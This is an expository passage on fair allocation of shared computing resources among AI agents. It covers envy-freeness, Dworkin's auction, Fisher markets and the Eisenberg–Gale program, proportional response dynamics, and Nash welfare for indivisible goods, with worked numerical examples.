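One possible reply is that people should face equal risks but need not be equal once those risks have turned out well or badly. Otsuka anticipated this reply and argued that it would also let the castaways start with unequal, randomly assigned stocks of tokens, provided they could insure against drawing a small one. Yet Dworkin had said that the auction would have no appeal if people came ashore with different amounts of money. In his response to Otsuka, Dworkin still insisted that equality concerns the risks and not how they turn out. Williams defends this position by distinguishing how institutions should act from how good the world is. On this view, a misfortune that nobody can repair makes the world worse, but it doesn't follow that any institution has treated the victim unjustly.

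For ordinary business risks, such as a data supplier failing, it seems reasonable to judge fairness before anyone knows who will be unlucky, because owners can buy insurance or keep reserves. Otsuka's objection is stronger for losses too large for any insurance to make up for, but these should be rare in a market for computing time.

### Equal currency for AI agents

In September 2025, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed using Dworkin's auction for AI agents. Each user would start with the same amount of a special agent currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, private datasets, priority slots for tasks and specialised tools. Larger bids might need the user's approval. The bids would set the prices, and users could receive more currency from time to time as their priorities changed.

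The aim is for no user to prefer another user's bundle and unspent currency to their own. The comparison includes unspent currency because an agent may buy little today to save for something its user wants more. That user's bundle alone would look poor, but the user would not want to swap.

Tomašev and colleagues present the equal sums partly as a way to offset differences in ability, since a more capable agent would have no more to spend than a less capable one. They concede that this may not be enough, because more capable agents may bid more effectively or get more out of the resources they win.

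The envy test detects only one of these two advantages. If a weak agent bids badly and gets a worse bundle, its owner will prefer someone else's, so the test detects the problem. (Tomašev and colleagues also allow a version in which the agents themselves judge whether they envy each other, but an agent too weak to bid well may also be too weak to notice that it did badly.) The test detects nothing if the weak agent gets half as much done with the same accelerator time. Two owners with the same goals and the same amount of currency could buy identical bundles and one could finish twice as much work, but neither would envy the other's bundle unless the agent counted as part of it.

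Dworkin faced the same difficulty with human talent. Equal tokens at the start do not give people equal opportunities if some can earn far more than others from the same land. He rejected what he called the starting-gate theory, which demands equal resources at the start and leaves everything afterwards to the market, because if justice requires an equal division when the castaways land, it is hard to see why equality would stop mattering a year later.

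One way to deal with differences in talent is to auction everyone's working time along with other resources. Dworkin rejected this because talented people would become slaves to their talents. Others would bid up the price of talented people's time, so the talented would have to do their best-paid work just to afford their own time. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) disputes this and concludes that, by abandoning the envy test here, Dworkin leaves an inequality between the talented and the untalented that egalitarians can't justify.

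The worry about slavery does not obviously apply to software. A provider could add access to the most capable models to the resources that users bid for with their equal sums. Tomašev and colleagues include model components in their list of resources, but they would not auction the agents themselves. Owners who brought agents from elsewhere would still have an advantage.

Dworkin's own remedy was another hypothetical insurance scheme, this one against having talents that earn little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof by the economist John Roemer that no such scheme can meet all four of these modest conditions: no alternative would be better for everyone, extra resources never make anybody worse off, people with the same preferences and abilities get the same resources, and the scheme never harms those it is meant to help. A designer who wanted to insure owners against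 having a weak agent would have to give up at least one of these conditions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* observes that measuring natural talent has seemed impossible, because people's abilities combine what they were born with and what they are responsible for. AI agents are easier to test, since a provider can give them all the same tasks, but a test can't show why an owner has a weak agent. One owner may be unable to afford a better one, while another may have picked a cheap model to save money. In Dworkin's terms, only the first owner has a claim to compensation.

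The auction also does nothing for people who have no agent or do not want one to act for them, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. And it has what economists call a *price of fairness*, the utility that is lost by insisting on a fair allocation. The highest total that A and B can reach is 12. The Nash optimum falls short of this by 0.33, the max-min allocation by 0.57 and the equal split by 2. So in this example the waste in a crude equal division costs several times as much as removing envy does. (Adding up utilities in this way assumes that A's and B's numbers are comparable.)

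### Counting what agents already have

All the tests so far depend only on what the mechanism hands out. An envy-free allocation treats B the same whether its owner's warehouse is already full of chips or empty. *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (Boehmer and Kreisel, 2026) calls this *equality of opportunity*, meaning equal treatment regardless of circumstances, and contrasts it with *equality of outcome*, which uses the allocation to even out the differences people started with.

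Their model gives each agent i an *initial utility* bᵢ. An allocation is envy-free in the new sense if, for every pair of agents i and j, either bᵢ + uᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ bⱼ + uᵢ(Xⱼ) or j receives nothing. Agent i values both bundles, Xᵢ and Xⱼ, by its own utility function uᵢ. Envy toward an agent that receives nothing does not count, because there are no resources to take from that agent to make the allocation fairer.

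Suppose B already has something worth 4 while A has nothing. The Nash optimum is no longer envy-free, because A has 6.67 but values B's position at 4 + 3.33 = 7.33. The sum rule's allocation becomes envy-free, and both agents finish with 8. If B has the whole data feed, A must have at least seven-eighths of the accelerator time to avoid envying B.

In bargaining, an outside offer worth 4 raised B's utility from 5 to 7, but here a head start of the same size means that B should get less. Whether a rich owner's advantage increases or reduces its agent's share therefore depends on whether the designer treats that advantage as bargaining power or as an inequality to correct.

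An allocation that passes the new test may not exist. Boehmer and Kreisel study items that can't be split, so they use a weaker test in which each agent may ignore one item in another agent's bundle. An allocation of all the items that passes this weaker test always exists when agents have no initial utilities, but may not exist when they do, even with two agents and four identical items.

In their example, two agents divide four items. One starts with 1 and values each item at 3, while the other starts with 10 and values each item at 10. If the richer agent gets any items, the poorer one needs three to catch up, since 1 + 9 = 10. But when the items are split three to one, the richer agent has 20 and values the other's position at 21, even after ignoring one of the other's items. Giving all four to the poorer agent widens this gap.

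Dividing the items more finely would not help. Under the stricter test, with no item ignored, the poorer agent would need at least 3.5 of the four items, but the richer agent would let it have at most 2.45. The agents conflict because they disagree about how many items it takes to close the gap. Boehmer and Kreisel also prove that deciding whether an acceptable allocation exists is NP-complete, so no method is likely to solve every large case quickly. The problem is manageable when the number of agents is small and fixed and the numbers involved are not too large.

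They solve this by weakening the test for agents that start ahead. When such an agent compares itself with a poorer one, it first disregards the items that make up for the poorer agent's worse start. How much these items count depends on the values of the agents that started behind, not those of the agent making the comparison. An allocation that passes this test always exists, and a simple procedure finds one. Agents take turns picking their favourite remaining item, but only the poorest take part at first. A richer agent joins once everyone already picking has reached that agent's starting level. In the example, the poorer agent picks three times and reaches 10, then the richer agent takes the last item.

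The weaker test can be too generous to agents that start with less. In an example from Boehmer and Kreisel, 100 items are divided among three agents, two of which start with nothing and the third with 10. The first agent gets the only item it wants, the second gets the other 99, and the third gets none, although it values every item at 50. This allocation passes because the test counts each item at the lowest value that any poorer agent puts on it, and the 99 items are worth nothing to the first agent. More balanced allocations also pass, so a designer would need a further rule to choose between them. The problem is smaller when poorer agents benefit at least as much from every item as richer ones do, because any allocation that passes the weaker test then also passes the original one.

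All of this requires the designer to know what each agent starts with and to compare it across agents, so it loses the main advantage of the envy test. Boehmer and Kreisel defend this with the example of ARMMAN, an Indian charity that runs health programmes for new mothers and can make only a limited number of phone calls each week. ARMMAN wants to use the calls to even out engagement between groups of mothers, and it has data on each mother's engagement, measured in the same units.

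A public body that shares out computing time among universities might be in a similar position. It could find out what machines each university has, and it may well want the poorer ones to catch up. The case is weaker for a commercial market. An owner may have more because it saved or invested, and Dworkin would say that others have no claim on the results of that choice. The provider also can't see most of what owners hold elsewhere, and owners have a reason not to disclose a private data centre if doing so would get them less accelerator time.

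## Markets with equal budgets and the prices that clear them

A provider can give every agent the same budget and let the agents buy what they want, instead of evening out what owners already have. Economists modeled this kind of sale long before Dworkin wrote about his castaways. In a *Fisher market*, named after Irving Fisher, buyers with fixed budgets compete for a fixed supply of divisible goods. The money is worthless outside the market, so buyers gain nothing by keeping it.

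A *competitive equilibrium* is a set of prices and an allocation in which every buyer has the best bundle it can afford at those prices, the buyers together get no more of any good than there is, and every good with a positive price sells out. *Equity, envy, and efficiency* (Varian, 1974) proposed giving everyone an equal share of each good and letting them trade to a competitive equilibrium. Economists call the result a *competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*. Giving everyone equal budgets leads to the same allocation, because equal shares are worth the same amount at any prices.

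The Wharton business school has used this method to allocate places on courses, according to *PDHCG* (2025). The scheduler in *Shockwave* (2022) gives every machine-learning job in a shared cluster of chips the same budget to spend on computing resources.

### The Eisenberg–Gale program

In 1959 the mathematicians Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale, who were studying bets on horse races, found a single optimisation problem whose solution is the equilibrium of a Fisher market. Their program chooses the allocation that maximises

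Σᵢ bᵢ log uᵢ(xᵢ),

where bᵢ is agent i's budget and uᵢ(xᵢ) is its utility from its bundle xᵢ. The only constraints are that nobody gets a negative amount and that the agents together get at most the one unit that exists of each good. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so with equal budgets the program simply maximises Nash welfare, with a disagreement point of zero.

The program contains no prices, but its solution reveals them. Let pⱼ be the rate at which the maximum would rise if there were slightly more of good j. Mathematicians call this number the *multiplier* of the supply constraint. Suppose values are additive and agent i values a unit of good j at vᵢⱼ. A little more of the good for agent i raises the objective at the rate bᵢvᵢⱼ/uᵢ. At the optimum, this rate can't be above pⱼ for any agent, and it must equal pⱼ for every agent that gets some of the good, since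 otherwise moving some of it to another agent would raise the total. In symbols,

bᵢvᵢⱼ/uᵢ ≤ pⱼ, with equality whenever xᵢⱼ > 0.

This one condition is enough to show that the multipliers are market-clearing prices.

- *Best value for money*: rearranging the condition gives vᵢⱼ/pⱼ ≤ uᵢ/bᵢ, again with equality for the goods that agent i gets. The left-hand side is utility per unit of money, so each agent gets only the goods that give it the most for its money.
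- *Whole budgets*: for the goods that agent i gets, multiplying the condition by xᵢⱼ gives pⱼxᵢⱼ = bᵢvᵢⱼxᵢⱼ/uᵢ. Summed over all goods, the left-hand side is what the agent spends. The right-hand side is bᵢ, because the terms vᵢⱼxᵢⱼ add up to uᵢ.
- *No leftovers*: if some of a good were left over, more of it would not help and its multiplier would be zero. But the condition makes the multiplier positive for any good that somebody values, so all such goods sell out.

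Conversely, the prices and bundles of any competitive equilibrium satisfy the same condition. Since the objective is concave (each further gain in utility adds less than the last), any allocation that satisfies this condition is optimal. The equilibrium allocations of this market with equal budgets are therefore exactly the Nash-optimal ones. If agents are honest, they get the same utilities whether the provider asks for their values and maximises the product of their utilities, or gives them equal budgets and lets prices adjust.

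### Why equal budgets are fair

The equilibrium is Pareto efficient whatever the budgets are. Each agent buys the best bundle it can afford, so any bundle it would prefer costs more than its budget. Any bundle it likes equally costs at least its budget, because otherwise the agent could buy that bundle and spend the rest on something extra. An allocation that made one agent better off and none worse off would therefore cost more than the total of all budgets. No such allocation is possible, because the agents spend all their money and every good sells out, so the goods together cost exactly that total.

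With equal budgets the equilibrium is also envy-free, for the same reason as Dworkin's auction: each agent could have afforded any other agent's bundle.

Proportionality also follows from the prices. With n agents, the total price of all the goods equals n budgets, so a bundle containing 1/n of every good costs one budget. Each agent could have afforded this equal share, so the bundle it bought is worth at least as much to it.

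These proofs work even if an agent knows nothing about the others except the prices, which is useful when owners keep their goals private.

### The prices for agents A and B

Suppose A and B each have a budget of 1. At equilibrium, the accelerator time costs 1.2 and the data feed costs 0.8. For each unit of money, A gets 8/1.2 = 6.67 of utility from accelerator time and 2/0.8 = 2.5 from data, so it spends its whole budget on accelerator time and gets 5/6 of the supply. B gets 6/1.2 = 5 from accelerator time and 4/0.8 = 5 from data, so both are equally good buys. It pays 0.2 for the remaining sixth of the accelerator time and 0.8 for the feed. Both resources sell out, and the utilities are 6.67 for A and 5 for B, the same as at the Nash optimum.

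The prices also explain why A gets all the benefit of trading. B buys both resources, so their prices must be in the ratio of B's values, 6 to 4. B gains nothing by trading at that rate, because what it gives up is worth as much to it as what it receives. A values the resources in the ratio 8 to 2, so it gains by buying accelerator time at these prices.

If B's values were also in the ratio 8 to 2, neither agent could gain by trading, and the market would do no better than the equal split. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) points out that the same happens when there is only one resource that everybody wants. This limits the market's usefulness for computing. If every agent wants only the newest chips, equal budgets just give each agent the same number of chips, unless agents can save their money for the days when they need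 chips most.

### Finding the prices without a central solver

Solving the Eisenberg–Gale program directly requires knowing all the agents' values. The textbook alternative is *tâtonnement*, in which an auctioneer raises the price of any good that buyers want too much of and lowers the price of any good they want too little of. This can fail even in very simple markets. If both resources cost 1, A and B both want only accelerator time, so its price should rise and the price of data should fall. If the auctioneer changes each price by 0.4, to 1.4 for accelerator time and 0.6 for data, B now wants 1.67 units of data and no accelerator time. The auctioneer then moves both prices back by 0.4, and the cycle repeats forever. Smaller steps would help, but choosing the right step takes some knowledge of the market.

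*Proportional response* is an iterative method that needs no step size. In each round, every agent divides its budget into bids for the different goods, and each good goes to the bidders in proportion to their bids. Each agent then works out what fraction of its utility came from each good and bids that fraction of its budget on that good in the next round.

A and B might start by bidding 0.5 on each resource, which gives each of them half of everything. A gets 4 of its 5 units of utility from accelerator time, so it next bids 0.8 on accelerator time and 0.2 on data. B gets 3 from accelerator time and 2 from data, so it bids 0.6 and 0.4. The price of each resource is the sum of the bids on it, so the prices become 1.4 for accelerator time and 0.6 for data.

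| | A's bids (time, data) | B's bids (time, data) | Prices (time, data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| After 1 round | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.40 | 1.40, 0.60 |
| After 2 rounds | 0.87, 0.13 | 0.49, 0.51 | 1.36, 0.64 |
| After 5 rounds | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.29, 0.71 | 1.27, 0.73 |
| After 10 rounds | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.21, 0.79 | 1.21, 0.79 |
| Equilibrium | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.8 | 1.2, 0.8 |

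The price of accelerator time first rises above its equilibrium level, because B takes longer than A to specialise, and then falls back. At equilibrium the bids stop changing. B gets 1 unit of utility from its sixth of the accelerator time and 4 from the feed, so it keeps bidding a fifth of its budget on accelerator time and four-fifths on the feed.

Tâtonnement with these two agents needed a well-chosen step, but proportional response always converges when utilities are linear, according to *Proportional Dynamics in Linear Fisher Markets with Auto-bidding* (2024). One reason is that the agents are jointly solving an optimisation problem without knowing it. Birnbaum, Devanur and Xiao showed that the rule is a form of mirror descent, a standard optimisation method, applied to a convex program that also describes the equilibrium, as recounted in *Proportional Dynamics in Exchange Economies*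 (2019).

Cheung, Cole and Tao (2018), in *Dynamics of Distributed Updating in Fisher Markets*, proved that the error after T rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T for a family of utilities that includes linear ones. With a more cautious version of the rule, the error shrinks geometrically, except when goods are perfect substitutes or useless without each other.

*Proportional Response Dynamics in Gross Substitutes Markets* (Cheung, Cole and Tao, 2025) extends the rule to utilities that the Eisenberg–Gale program can't handle. An agent bids on each good in proportion to the amount it holds multiplied by the good's marginal value to it. It thus behaves as if the prices were those at which it would have chosen its last bundle. The prices still converge under some standard conditions if the goods are *gross substitutes*, meaning that raising the price of one good never reduces demand for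 another.

Ten rounds bring both prices to within 2% of equilibrium here, and software agents could run ten rounds in well under a second. But the convergence proofs assume that agents follow the rule, and a self-interested agent may do better by bidding differently.

### Diminishing returns

The equivalence between the market and the Nash optimum depends on how utility grows with quantity. Garg, Tao and Végh (2024) explain in *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* that it holds when utilities are *homogeneous of degree one*, meaning that doubling everything an agent receives doubles its utility. This covers the additive values of A and B, as well as an agent that needs processors and memory in a fixed ratio, since doubling both doubles the work it can do.

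The equal-budget market and the Nash rule can give different allocations when agents have diminishing returns. Suppose accelerator time is the only resource. A's utility is proportional to its share, and B's is proportional to the square root of its share, so B needs four times as much time to get twice the benefit. With equal budgets, the market gives each agent half. The Nash rule gives A two-thirds and B one-third, so B envies A.

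The proof that agents spend their whole budgets fails in this case. It relied on an agent's utility being equal to the marginal value of each good times the amount the agent has, summed over all goods. With diminishing returns, that sum can be smaller than the utility. At the Nash optimum, the multiplier for accelerator time is 1.5. At that price A's two-thirds costs 1, but B's third costs only 0.5, so B still has half its budget and would like to spend it.

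Each agent still gets at least half the utility of the best bundle it can afford. By the optimality condition, extra spending gives an agent at most uᵢ/bᵢ of utility per unit of money, so spending a second full budget would add at most uᵢ. With equal budgets, no agent therefore values another's bundle at more than twice its own. Garg and colleagues prove this for all concave utilities. They also prove that every competitive equilibrium has at least 69% of the highest possible Nash welfare (measured as a geometric mean), and that no better guarantee is possible.

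When the market and the Nash rule disagree, the market has the stronger claim to fairness because it is exactly envy-free. But its equilibrium can be very hard to find. If agents have no use for more than a certain amount of a good, which is probably common among agents with a particular job to do, computing an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so a fast general method probably doesn't exist. The computer scientist Kamal Jain, quoted by Cheung and colleagues, remarked, "If your laptop cannot find it, neither can the market." There may also be several equilibria, and one can give an agent many times the utility that another does.

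The Nash optimum, by contrast, determines each agent's utility uniquely, and standard software can find it. For a wide class of utilities, including any in which each good has its own diminishing returns, Garg and colleagues show that the Nash optimum gives every agent at least half the utility it would get in its best equilibrium. A provider whose agents have limited needs would probably do better to compute the Nash optimum than to hope that a market settles on a good equilibrium, though some agents may then envy others.

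### Money that agents would rather keep

Owners who pay in dollars have other uses for the money, so their agents should stop buying when the price is higher than the benefit. Suppose A's and B's values are in dollars. If each owner can spend only $1, nothing changes, because every dollar buys at least $5 of value and both agents spend all they have. If each can spend $10, accelerator time instead costs between $6 and $8 in equilibrium, so only A buys it, and the feed costs between $2 and $4, so only B buys it. A receives $8 of value and B receives $4, which is the largest total any allocation can give.

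With real money and ample budgets, the market follows the sum rule rather than Nash's. No agent would prefer another's bundle at the price paid for it, but the market favours whoever can turn a resource into the most dollars, and an owner with little money may get nothing. A provider that wants the Nash optimum therefore has a strong reason to use tokens.

Online advertisers pay real money but often tell their bidding software to get as much value as it can from a fixed budget. When all bidders do this, the market is exactly a linear Fisher market, as *Proportional Dynamics in Linear Fisher Markets with Auto-bidding* notes. Many advertisers also demand a minimum return on what they spend. *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers* (2026) extends the Eisenberg–Gale program to these buyers and proves that equilibrium prices are still unique and the outcome is Pareto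 efficient. First-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, lead to the same outcome if every buyer bids one fixed multiple of its value for each item.

### Unequal budgets

When budgets differ, the Eisenberg–Gale program maximises the product of the agents' utilities, each raised to the power of that agent's budget. Economists call this product *weighted Nash welfare*.

| Budgets of A and B | Prices (time, data) | A's share of accelerator time | Utilities of A and B |
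|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.2, 0.8 | 5/6 | 6.67 and 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.8, 1.2 | 5/9 | 4.44 and 6.67 |
| 2 and 1 | 2, 1 | 1 | 8 and 4 |

Doubling A's budget increases its utility by only a fifth. A wants accelerator time and already had most of it, so much of the extra money raises the price.

The result is still Pareto efficient, but the poorer agent may envy the richer one. When B has twice as much money as A, A values its own bundle at 4.44 and B's at 5.56. The result is still fair in a weighted sense. Brânzei and colleagues define proportionality for this case as giving each agent a share of the utility it would get from everything that is at least as large as its share of the total budget. A has a third of the money, so it must get at least a third of that utility, and it gets 44%.

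Whether a market's allocation is fair depends on where the budgets come from. Google has an internal market in which teams spend credits on the chips that train AI models. *Resource Allocation and Conversion along the Org Chart* (Deng, Fikioris and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google employees, says that the budgets express the company's priorities and that proportional shares serve those priorities rather than social equity. Google could instead give each team a fixed percentage of every kind of chip, but a team's share of chips that it can't use would go to waste.

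Deng and colleagues study a fuller version of this market, in which some chips belong to one branch of the company and some jobs can run on several kinds of chip. A single Eisenberg–Gale program seems unable to solve this version, because each branch passes on every credit it collects and each credit is good for only one type of resource. Earmarking credits can waste resources. If A and B each had half a credit for accelerator time and half for data, they would end up with the equal split, so whoever sets the earmarks has to know what the teams need.

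Their algorithm finds the prices by solving a series of convex programs, from the top of the company down. Teams may also cap the amount they want. The algorithm then starts by assuming that every team will spend its full budget, finds the prices, reduces each assumed budget to what the team would spend at those prices, and repeats. Deng and colleagues prove that this process converges to the only allocation that solves the problem. They ran it on four sets of real data from Google's market, and it converged on all four. These runs did not test whether teams get more done than they would under simpler rules.

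### Robots and tasks

*DISPATCH* (Liu, Mohanty and colleagues, 2025) uses the Eisenberg–Gale program to assign robots with different skills to tasks in different places. The tasks are the buyers and the robots are the goods. A task's budget is its importance, and its utility from a robot depends on how well the robot's skills fit and how far the robot must travel.

Each task gets exactly one robot. This simplifies the program to an ordinary assignment problem but removes the guarantee against envy, since the same robot may be the best one for two tasks. Liu and colleagues prove only that the assignment is Pareto efficient.

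The robots don't know where all the tasks are at the start, so the researchers tried two methods. In one, a central program computes the Eisenberg–Gale assignment during training and rewards robots for approaching the tasks it gives them. After training, the robots act on what they and their neighbours can see. In the other, the robots explore with unlimited communication, and each time they find a certain number of tasks, the program assigns free robots to them.

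The two baselines were the assignment with the best total fit between robots and tasks and the one with the shortest worst-case journey. The table gives results for 15 simulated robots. Fairness is measured by Jain's index, which is 1 when every task has the same ratio of utility to importance and falls as the ratios spread out.

| Method | Completion time | Total distance | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
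| Eisenberg–Gale, full information | 3.10 | 25.25 | 0.727 |
| Eisenberg–Gale, trained robots | 3.01 | 26.19 | 0.717 |
| Eisenberg–Gale, explore and assign | 6.90 | 46.82 | 0.715 |
| Best total fit | 6.14 | 24.9 | 0.572 |
| Shortest worst-case journey | 6.77 | 25.4 | 0.568 |

The trained robots did almost as well as a planner with full information, which is impressive. The fairness comparison is less impressive because the index divides utility by importance, which neither baseline takes into account. With three robots, the fairness advantage nearly disappeared, at 0.83 against 0.81 for the assignment with the best total fit. In a simulated warehouse with five robots, the Eisenberg–Gale assignment scored 0.745 against 0.613 for the best total fit, but took 5% longer.

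In a further experiment with seven robots, the researchers replaced the Eisenberg–Gale reward with one that only encouraged robots to spread out over the tasks, and dropped a reward for work done. Completion time rose from 2.75 to 3.62, but fairness fell only from 0.755 to 0.737. Most of the fairness in this experiment therefore did not come from the equilibrium. All the robots work for one team, so the results don't show how rival owners would fare.

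### Sharing a cloud among different models

*Fair Resource Allocation for Fleet Intelligence* (Baser, Kale and colleagues, 2025) presents Fair-Synergy, a system that divides a cloud's computing power among devices such as drones, each of which runs its own machine-learning model. The researchers measured how accuracy improves with resources for several image and language models and found diminishing returns in all of them. They model an agent's accuracy as (r + x)^γ, where r is its own computing power, x is what it gets from the cloud, and γ is between 0 and 1. Easy tasks have a low γ and soon stop benefiting from more power. For training, they multiply this by a second factor of the same form for labelled data.

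In 1,000 random trials, Fair-Synergy's total accuracy was up to 25% higher than that of the other methods when agents were running their models and up to 11% higher when they were training them. The advantage grew with the number of agents.

| Compared with (100 agents) | Gain when running models | Gain when training models |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of logarithms, all tasks equally hard | 6% | 30% |
| Equal shares and two max-min rules | 13% | 51% |
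| Random shares | 21% | 76% |

Fair-Synergy maximises total accuracy, so its lead on that measure is unsurprising. The stricter max-min rule was better for the worst-off agents. Fair-Synergy's fairness condition adds up changes in accuracy, whereas proportional fairness adds up percentage changes, so the allocation follows the sum rule rather than Nash's, although Baser and colleagues call it proportionally fair. The sum-of-logarithms baseline is the closest to the Nash optimum, but it ignores differences in difficulty, which the Nash optimum would take into account.

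The two rules can divide the cloud very differently in their model. Suppose two agents have no computing power of their own, and γ is 0.3 for one and 0.9 for the other. Nash's rule gives the agent with the easier task (γ = 0.3) a quarter of the cloud, however large the cloud is. The sum rule gives it 20% of a cloud with one unit of computing power, but only 3% of a cloud with ten.

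## Goods that cannot be split

A hotel room, a reserved machine or the last pair of headphones in a warehouse cannot be split between agents, whereas a cloud's computing power can be divided into almost any fractions. If two agents want the same indivisible good, the one who doesn't get it envies the one who does, so the only envy-free outcome is to give it to neither.

Adding a second good does not always make a fair division possible. Suppose the accelerator time and the data feed must each go whole to either A or B. If A gets the accelerator time and B gets the feed, B values the feed at 4 and the accelerator time at 6. If they swap, A values the feed at 2 and the accelerator time at 8. If one agent gets both goods, the other gets nothing. Every way of handing out both goods therefore leaves one agent envious and with less than the 5 that proportionality requires.

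Prices can't solve the problem either, because no price clears the market. If each agent has a budget of 1, both want the accelerator time when it costs 1 or less, and neither can afford it when it costs more.

Research on whole goods therefore relies on a weaker test, which Boehmer and Kreisel adapted for agents that start out unequal. An allocation is *envy-free up to one good* if, whenever one agent envies another, taking some single good out of the other's bundle would end the envy. Formally, for every pair of agents i and j, either j has nothing or Xⱼ contains a good g such that

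uᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(Xⱼ without g).

The removal is only hypothetical. An allocation that gives A the accelerator time and B the feed passes the test, because A's bundle is empty without the accelerator time. An allocation that gives A both goods fails, because B would still envy A for the feed. The test is weak when bundles are small. If every agent gets exactly one good, any allocation passes, however unequal the goods are.

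The test is also easy to pass with the *round-robin* method, in which agents take turns picking their favourite remaining good. If we count rounds from an agent's first turn, that agent picks first in every round, so it likes each of its picks at least as much as whatever another agent takes in that round. It can only envy the goods that others took before its first turn, and each of them took at most one. But round-robin gives everyone nearly the same number of goods, even when two agents would both gain from trading one good for two, so the result may not be Pareto efficient.

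### The maximum-Nash-welfare theorem

Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* that, when values are additive, every allocation of whole goods that maximises Nash welfare is both Pareto efficient and envy-free up to one good. The Game Theory Society (2024) gave the paper its Kalai Prize for work connecting game theory and computer science.

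Pareto efficiency is immediate, since an allocation that made one agent better off and none worse off would have a larger product. For the other half, suppose that agent i envies agent j whichever single good leaves j's bundle. Among the goods in that bundle that i values, let g be the one with the smallest ratio uⱼ(g)/uᵢ(g), so that j gives up as little as possible for each unit of utility that i gains. Moving g to i multiplies the product of utilities by

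(1 + uᵢ(g)/uᵢ(Xᵢ)) × (1 − uⱼ(g)/uⱼ(Xⱼ)).

A little algebra shows that this is above 1 exactly when

(uⱼ(g)/uᵢ(g)) × (uᵢ(Xᵢ) + uᵢ(g)) < uⱼ(Xⱼ).

The first factor on the left is at most uⱼ(Xⱼ)/uᵢ(Xⱼ), the ratio for the whole bundle, because g has the smallest ratio of any good in the bundle. The second is less than uᵢ(Xⱼ), because i would still envy j if g were removed from j's bundle. Multiplying the two bounds gives the inequality. The move would therefore increase the product, which is impossible if the product was already at its maximum.

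(If every allocation gives somebody zero, the rule first finds the largest group of agents that can all get something and then maximises the product within that group.)

Maximising the sum gives no such guarantee. Suppose the accelerator time comes in four whole blocks, each worth 2 to A and 1.5 to B, while the feed is still worth 2 to A and 4 to B. The sum rule gives each good to whoever values it most, so A gets all four blocks and B gets the feed. B values its own bundle at 4 but would value A's at 4.5 even with one block removed, so the allocation fails the test. The Nash rule moves one block to B. A's utility is then 6 and B's is 5.5, which raises the product from 32 to 33, and neither agent envies the other at all.

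Caragiannis and colleagues show that maximising the lowest utility can also fail the test, and that adding the test as a constraint to either rule can make the allocation Pareto inefficient. Their first idea was to compute the equal-budget market as if the goods were divisible and then round the result to whole goods, but they abandoned it after finding a case in which every rounding fails.

They also measured the Nash rule against the *maximin share*, the most an agent could be sure of getting if it divided the goods into n bundles, one per agent, and received the one it liked least. With two whole goods, B's maximin share is 4, which is what it gets. The Nash rule guarantees each agent only a fraction 2/(1 + √(4n − 3)) of its maximin share. This is about 62% for two agents and 50% for three, and it falls further as n grows. The worst cases seem to be rare in practice. On 1,281 real problems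 from Spliddit, a free website for dividing goods, the rule gave everyone the full maximin share more than 95% of the time and never less than three-quarters of it.

Spliddit switched to the Nash rule in May 2016. A user dividing an inheritance among four brothers had tried the site's demo with three people and five equally valued goods, and asked why one person got three goods while the others got one each. The old method guaranteed everyone their maximin share, which in this case was one good, and then maximised the total value. The Nash rule gives two people two goods each and the third person one.

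The theorem assumes additive values, which limits its use for AI agents, because an agent may need a processor and a licence together and have no use for either alone. When goods complement each other like this, there may be no allocation that is both Pareto efficient and envy-free up to one good. If goods are partial substitutes, so that each adds less the more an agent already has, the Nash rule satisfies a weaker version of envy-freeness up to one good. In this version, an agent counts only the value that another agent's goods would add to its own.

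### Computing the best allocation

The Nash optimum is easy to compute for divisible goods but hard to compute for whole goods. There are nᵐ ways to give m goods to n agents, and the problem is NP-hard even when all agents agree on the value of every good. Caragiannis and colleagues nevertheless solved problems with 50 agents and 150 goods in under 30 seconds when each agent spread 1,000 points over the goods. A provider with a few dozen agents can therefore probably compute the exact optimum.

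For larger markets, theorists study how close to the maximum Nash welfare a fast method is guaranteed to get. A method has an approximation factor of 1.25, for example, if its Nash welfare (as a geometric mean) is always at least 1/1.25, or 80%, of the maximum. *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* (Viswanathan, 2026) recounts that Lee first ruled out factors below 1.00008 and that later work raised this limit to 1.069, assuming that P ≠ NP. Under that assumption, no fast method can guarantee more than about 93.5% of the maximum.

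Viswanathan raised the limit to 1.076, or 92.9%, but under a stronger assumption, the unique games conjecture, which says that a certain labelling puzzle is hard to solve even approximately. The proof builds a market in which two-thirds of the agents can each get a large good and the rest get only small ones. The market can be in one of two situations, and telling them apart is as hard as solving the puzzle. In the first, if the large goods go to the right agents, the others can split all the small goods equally. In the second, in the cases that matter, at least 16/81 of the value of the small goods appeals only to agents that already have a large one. The remaining third of the agents then have at most 65/81 as much between them as in the first situation, which lowers the geometric mean over all agents by a factor of at least the cube root of 81/65, or 1.076.

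The best factor from 2018 until July 2026 was e^(1/e), about 1.445, which guarantees 69% of the maximum. Garg and colleagues proved the same 69% guarantee for competitive equilibria with diminishing returns. A simple case shows where the factor comes from. Suppose 100 agents have identical values, and there are 63 huge goods and many tiny ones. Giving 63 agents a huge good each and dividing the tiny goods equally among all 100 is envy-free up to one good. The Nash optimum gives all the tiny goods to the 37 agents without a huge one, so each of them gets 2.7 times as much, and the geometric mean rises by a factor of 2.7 to the power 0.37, or about 1.445. No other split between the two groups gives a larger loss. *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that with identical values no allocation that is envy-free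 up to one good can be worse than this, and notes that the loss shrinks towards zero as individual goods become small.

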